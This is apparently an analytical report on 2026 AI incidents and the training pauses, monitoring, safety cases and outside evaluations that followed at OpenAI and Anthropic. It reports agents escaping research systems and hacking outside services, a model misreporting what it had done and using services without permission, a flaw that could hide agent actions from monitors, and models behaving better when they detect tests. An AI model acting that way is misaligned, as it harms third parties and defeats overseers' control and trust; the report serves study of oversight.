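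OpenAI published this account several weeks after it began restoring access, and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since then. On the same day, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reported that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI's statement about safeguards may have been accurate, since it covered only the redeployment of one model, but the repairs plainly hadn't made its research as a whole safe.

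OpenAI's first response to the attack went further than the two-week pause. It stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and the company said these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

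Even so, OpenAI began rolling out the model whose abilities had worried it, GPT-6 Astra, 16 days after announcing the pause. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest training run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September. The rollout began two days later.

Anthropic's August stop is harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the breaches, which the company disclosed on 30 July. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some training environments. It also delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks at some point. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which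 draws on TechCrunch's reporting, includes the company's statement that it made this decision independently of any security incidents. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so delaying it affects scaling more directly than pausing a few environments does. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, but it still delayed a new generation of models, whatever the reason.

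OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October and announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

The pause also led to a lasting change. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on simulated websites and stored copies of web pages, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would find it worthwhile to cut its data centres off from the internet, because he thought it would practically have to move its research teams into the buildings. Training on stored copies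 of the web is a cheaper way to keep models off the internet.

By 5 November, OpenAI had announced another model, which its *Safety* news page lists as "GPT‑6 Cyber: Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". The title presents alignment as a feature of the product, in cybersecurity, the field where OpenAI's agents had caused the most trouble that summer.

### How much time the stops cost

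OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, but that is a poor measure of the delay. Smaller training runs continued in August, while some other work was delayed by much more than two weeks. Researchers could also use a pause to prepare the next run, and so might lose less time than the pause lasted.

The new safeguards could eventually delay developers more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) it watched. If a training job consisted entirely of monitored inference and the company had no spare chips, a 55-day job would take 66 days. The extra 11 days would equal the whole September pause. In practice, only part of a training run is inference, and a rich company can buy more chips. But every run needs the extra computing power, even after press coverage fades.

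OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". In the statement relayed by InfoCom, it also said that the September pause had hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. The competitive harm is plausible, though OpenAI has an interest in looking careful and was arguing for common rules when it made that statement. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic a clear lead among the most capable models, and suggested that Anthropic use it to hold back its next large model until the end of the year, unless somebody caught up. Unless competitors show similar restraint, a pause at one company may mainly change which company is ahead.

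### Incidents, tests and papers

None of the companies cited a published analysis of why an alignment method fails when explaining these stops. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their systems misbehaved in use, in training or in tests. Their own staff or software usually noticed first, though Hugging Face was the one to disclose the attack on it.

An incident is a stronger reason to stop than a paper. It involves a system the company is using now, so nobody has to argue about whether a result from a small model or a planted backdoor applies to it. There may also be a victim, who can complain to the press or a lawyer. Until the company knows how the incident happened, continuing the same work risks a repeat within days. A paper usually describes something that might go wrong later, so its readers can study it while training continues.

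Research may still have contributed to the halt in training. OpenAI said an AI monitor detected the September incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company's monitoring examines models' written reasoning where it is available, and researchers had warned developers not to train models in ways that make this reasoning less honest. If the warning kept the reasoning useful, it helped the company notice the failure that stopped training, though an outsider reading the announcement would see only the incident.

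OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a demonstrated alignment failure slowing a developer down. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled it because the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

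But these tests showed that a particular model was badly aligned, without necessarily explaining why the training had failed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers would soon notice an assistant that used outside services without permission. The case therefore gives only modest support to Wei Dai's premise that leaders wait while a safety problem they understand remains open. Hidden deception alone would have been a better test, but OpenAI found it at the same time as the unauthorized use of services.

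The cancellation is also weak evidence about scaling, because OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the product of pre-training, for more reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series. The company could therefore keep the most expensive part of the work, and it lost one release that would have come less than a month after the previous one.

### Security, lawsuits and publicity

Computer security, rather than alignment, explains much of what happened in August and September. Astra's possible Critical rating triggered stricter rules that OpenAI had written beforehand, and the September incident began with a configuration error that gave a model limited internet access. Security and alignment are not fully separate here, because a well-aligned model would not have exploited the error. But OpenAI's main response was to close off internet access, which would have made sense even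 without any alignment research.

Legal exposure probably mattered too, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect to be sued. But the known lawsuits came too late to explain the pauses. Florida's attorney general asked a court in late September to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. California sued in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers may have foreseen such cases, and the risk of another could make the company stop sooner next time. A failure analysis could then also serve as evidence that the company had known about a danger.

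Publicity clearly influenced what OpenAI disclosed. Its officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In September it began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour, starting with six cases, the earliest from October 2025.

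OpenAI's withdrawal of the long-running model is the best evidence that a company will also stop without such pressure. Its staff liked using the model, and the public heard about the withdrawal only after access had begun to return. But the decision concerned internal use, and it was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying the largest training run.

OpenAI relies on containment during training but more on alignment once a model has wider access. In September, a containment failure stopped training, and poor alignment results stopped a release. If this pattern holds, showing that an alignment method doesn't work is more likely to affect a release than a training run.

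### Repairing the latest symptom

In his July criticism of OpenAI's patching, Mowshowitz also argued that if a model suddenly finds several surprising ways out of its restricted environment, a smarter model will find more, even after OpenAI has closed the known ones. Some readers of OpenAI's account asked what was unexpected about it. Mowshowitz thought they had a point, and that people had become numb to models behaving this way.

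Later events partly supported his view. OpenAI hardened its research systems in August, but a model still reached the internet a month later. Red-teaming during the September pause then found more ways for a model to get out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. The two organisations hadn't verified the repairs when they published their findings in October, three weeks after training had resumed.

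OpenAI's repairs did help. Its monitor caught the September incident, and the company contained it before it became another Hugging Face incident. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Removing live internet access from training also does more than patch known escape routes, because it protects against ones that nobody has thought of yet.

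These measures don't explain why the models keep trying. OpenAI's work on the long-running model is a small example of a fix that addresses a cause. The researchers found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions more than GPT-6 Astra had, which suggests that such gains can disappear in the next model.

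In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Sean Heelan objected to what he saw as OpenAI's default position that reinforcement learning must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He thought the public expected training to go ahead only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. By that standard, a company that found a new failure would have to pause training until it could give the guarantee again, rather than fix the failure while training continued.

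### Giving failures a formal place

OpenAI moved some way towards the second rule on 28 September, when it published its guidelines for safety cases in training. It called a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case matters for failure analysis because it lists the premises a decision depends on. Suppose the maker of the bank's chatbot wants to let it move money, and argues in its safety case that the chatbot will refuse improper transfers because training taught it a general rule against them. A researcher then shows that the chatbot follows the rule only in plain English. This disproves a premise the approval was based on, though it doesn't prove that anyone will steal money. The company has to find other evidence, restrict the chatbot or withdraw the approval.

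With a safety case, the company has to show again that the chatbot is safe, rather than the researcher having to persuade the company that it is dangerous. If the case depended on the premise, a paper that would otherwise have been treated as only an interesting result can now be a reason to stop.

OpenAI's proposal includes rules for making this work. 卜 describes the main ones in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

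By November, OpenAI had connected part of this to its computers through Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. In principle, withdrawing the approval can stop the job almost at once.

How often failures will stop anything depends on the quality of the cases. An OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom says thousands of the company's researchers build and change training environments. If each environment needs its own approval, the approvals could become routine. The leaders with a veto also work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto too. He praised the guidelines but worried that a list of known risks would miss the ones nobody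 has thought of. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

Developers can also write a safety case so that no single failure matters much. If the case relies on either alignment or containment to prevent harm, showing that alignment would fail to do so still leaves containment to support the conclusion, at least formally.

Critics can use a safety case to stop a training run, but developers also benefit because they can use it to start one. In a policy statement that September, OpenAI wrote that safety "is what allows progress to go further".

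### What a full argument would need

A proper safety case based on alignment would need a great deal of evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the danger that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results.

Under the plan, the company trains the system through debate. One copy of the system argues for an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. People judge only small parts of the debate. The designers hope to set rewards that make honesty the best strategy for both copies.

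The argument has four main claims. The right-hand column gives an example of a finding that would defeat each one.

| Claim | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the system close to the best possible play | The system avoids some winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them |
| A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′ | Debaters can win with false arguments whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time |
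| Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the system is in use | New kinds of task raise the error rate faster than training lowers it |
| A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A few bad actions are enough for a disaster |

The last claim limits where the company could use such a system. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the company can retrain it. Then ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $10,000 and the company retrains after every 100 decisions, it risks at most $1 million between retrainings, which a large company could accept. If one decision could cost $10 billion, a low error rate wouldn't be very reassuring.

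Buhl and colleagues try to keep ρ small by putting the research agent in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each session of perhaps 12 hours. The incidents of 2026 show that a company can wrongly believe it has isolated a model. Such a mistake would undermine the fourth claim even if debate training worked perfectly. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access brings its practice closer to the offline setup in the sketch.

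The researchers say that nobody can yet turn their sketch into a strong alignment argument. In particular, they don't know how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding good strategies during training. They are hopeful about solving this, and think several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws.

A regulator that required a strong alignment case today would therefore stop the system they describe even without a new failure analysis, while one that accepted any reasonable-looking document would stop almost nothing. Failure analysis would make the most difference under a standard between the two, which a developer can meet with evidence that somebody might later overturn. Automated repair would then shorten the delay whenever an AI agent could quickly produce acceptable new evidence.

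### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All of this depends on researchers being able to trigger failures. That becomes harder if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. OpenAI tells its teams to watch for this in its guidelines.

Tests can miss most of a model's misbehaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, researchers would expect to see ten failures in 500 realistic tests, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 24,000. If the same model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, they would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none, although the model is just as dangerous to its users. They would need 5,000 tests to expect ten failures again.

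When a model can recognize a test, the failures that researchers do find can also be weaker evidence, because a developer could say that the model knew the situation was artificial and was playing along. Real incidents are harder to dismiss, which may be another reason they have stopped more work than laboratory results have. But they are hard to study. When OpenAI tested the long-running model's new safeguards by replaying situations in which it had misbehaved, the model didn't always try the same thing again, partly because the company couldn't recreate the conditions exactly.

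Researchers can challenge overconfidence by applying this problem to a developer's safety case. If the case depends on alignment tests, it must assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A researcher who shows that the model can tell when it is being tested defeats that assumption without having to find any particular bad behaviour. The developer would then need other evidence, such as from monitoring real use or examining what happens inside the model.

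Monitoring may not fill the gap for long. In its December proposal for limits on superhuman AI, OpenAI said models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. It wanted companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed level of capability. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The suggested measure of capability, how well a model predicts text, also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures for it.

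Outsiders are starting to get better access to the models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they can receive unfinished versions of models, training data and internal documents. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it wanted the evaluators to find failures it might not have anticipated.
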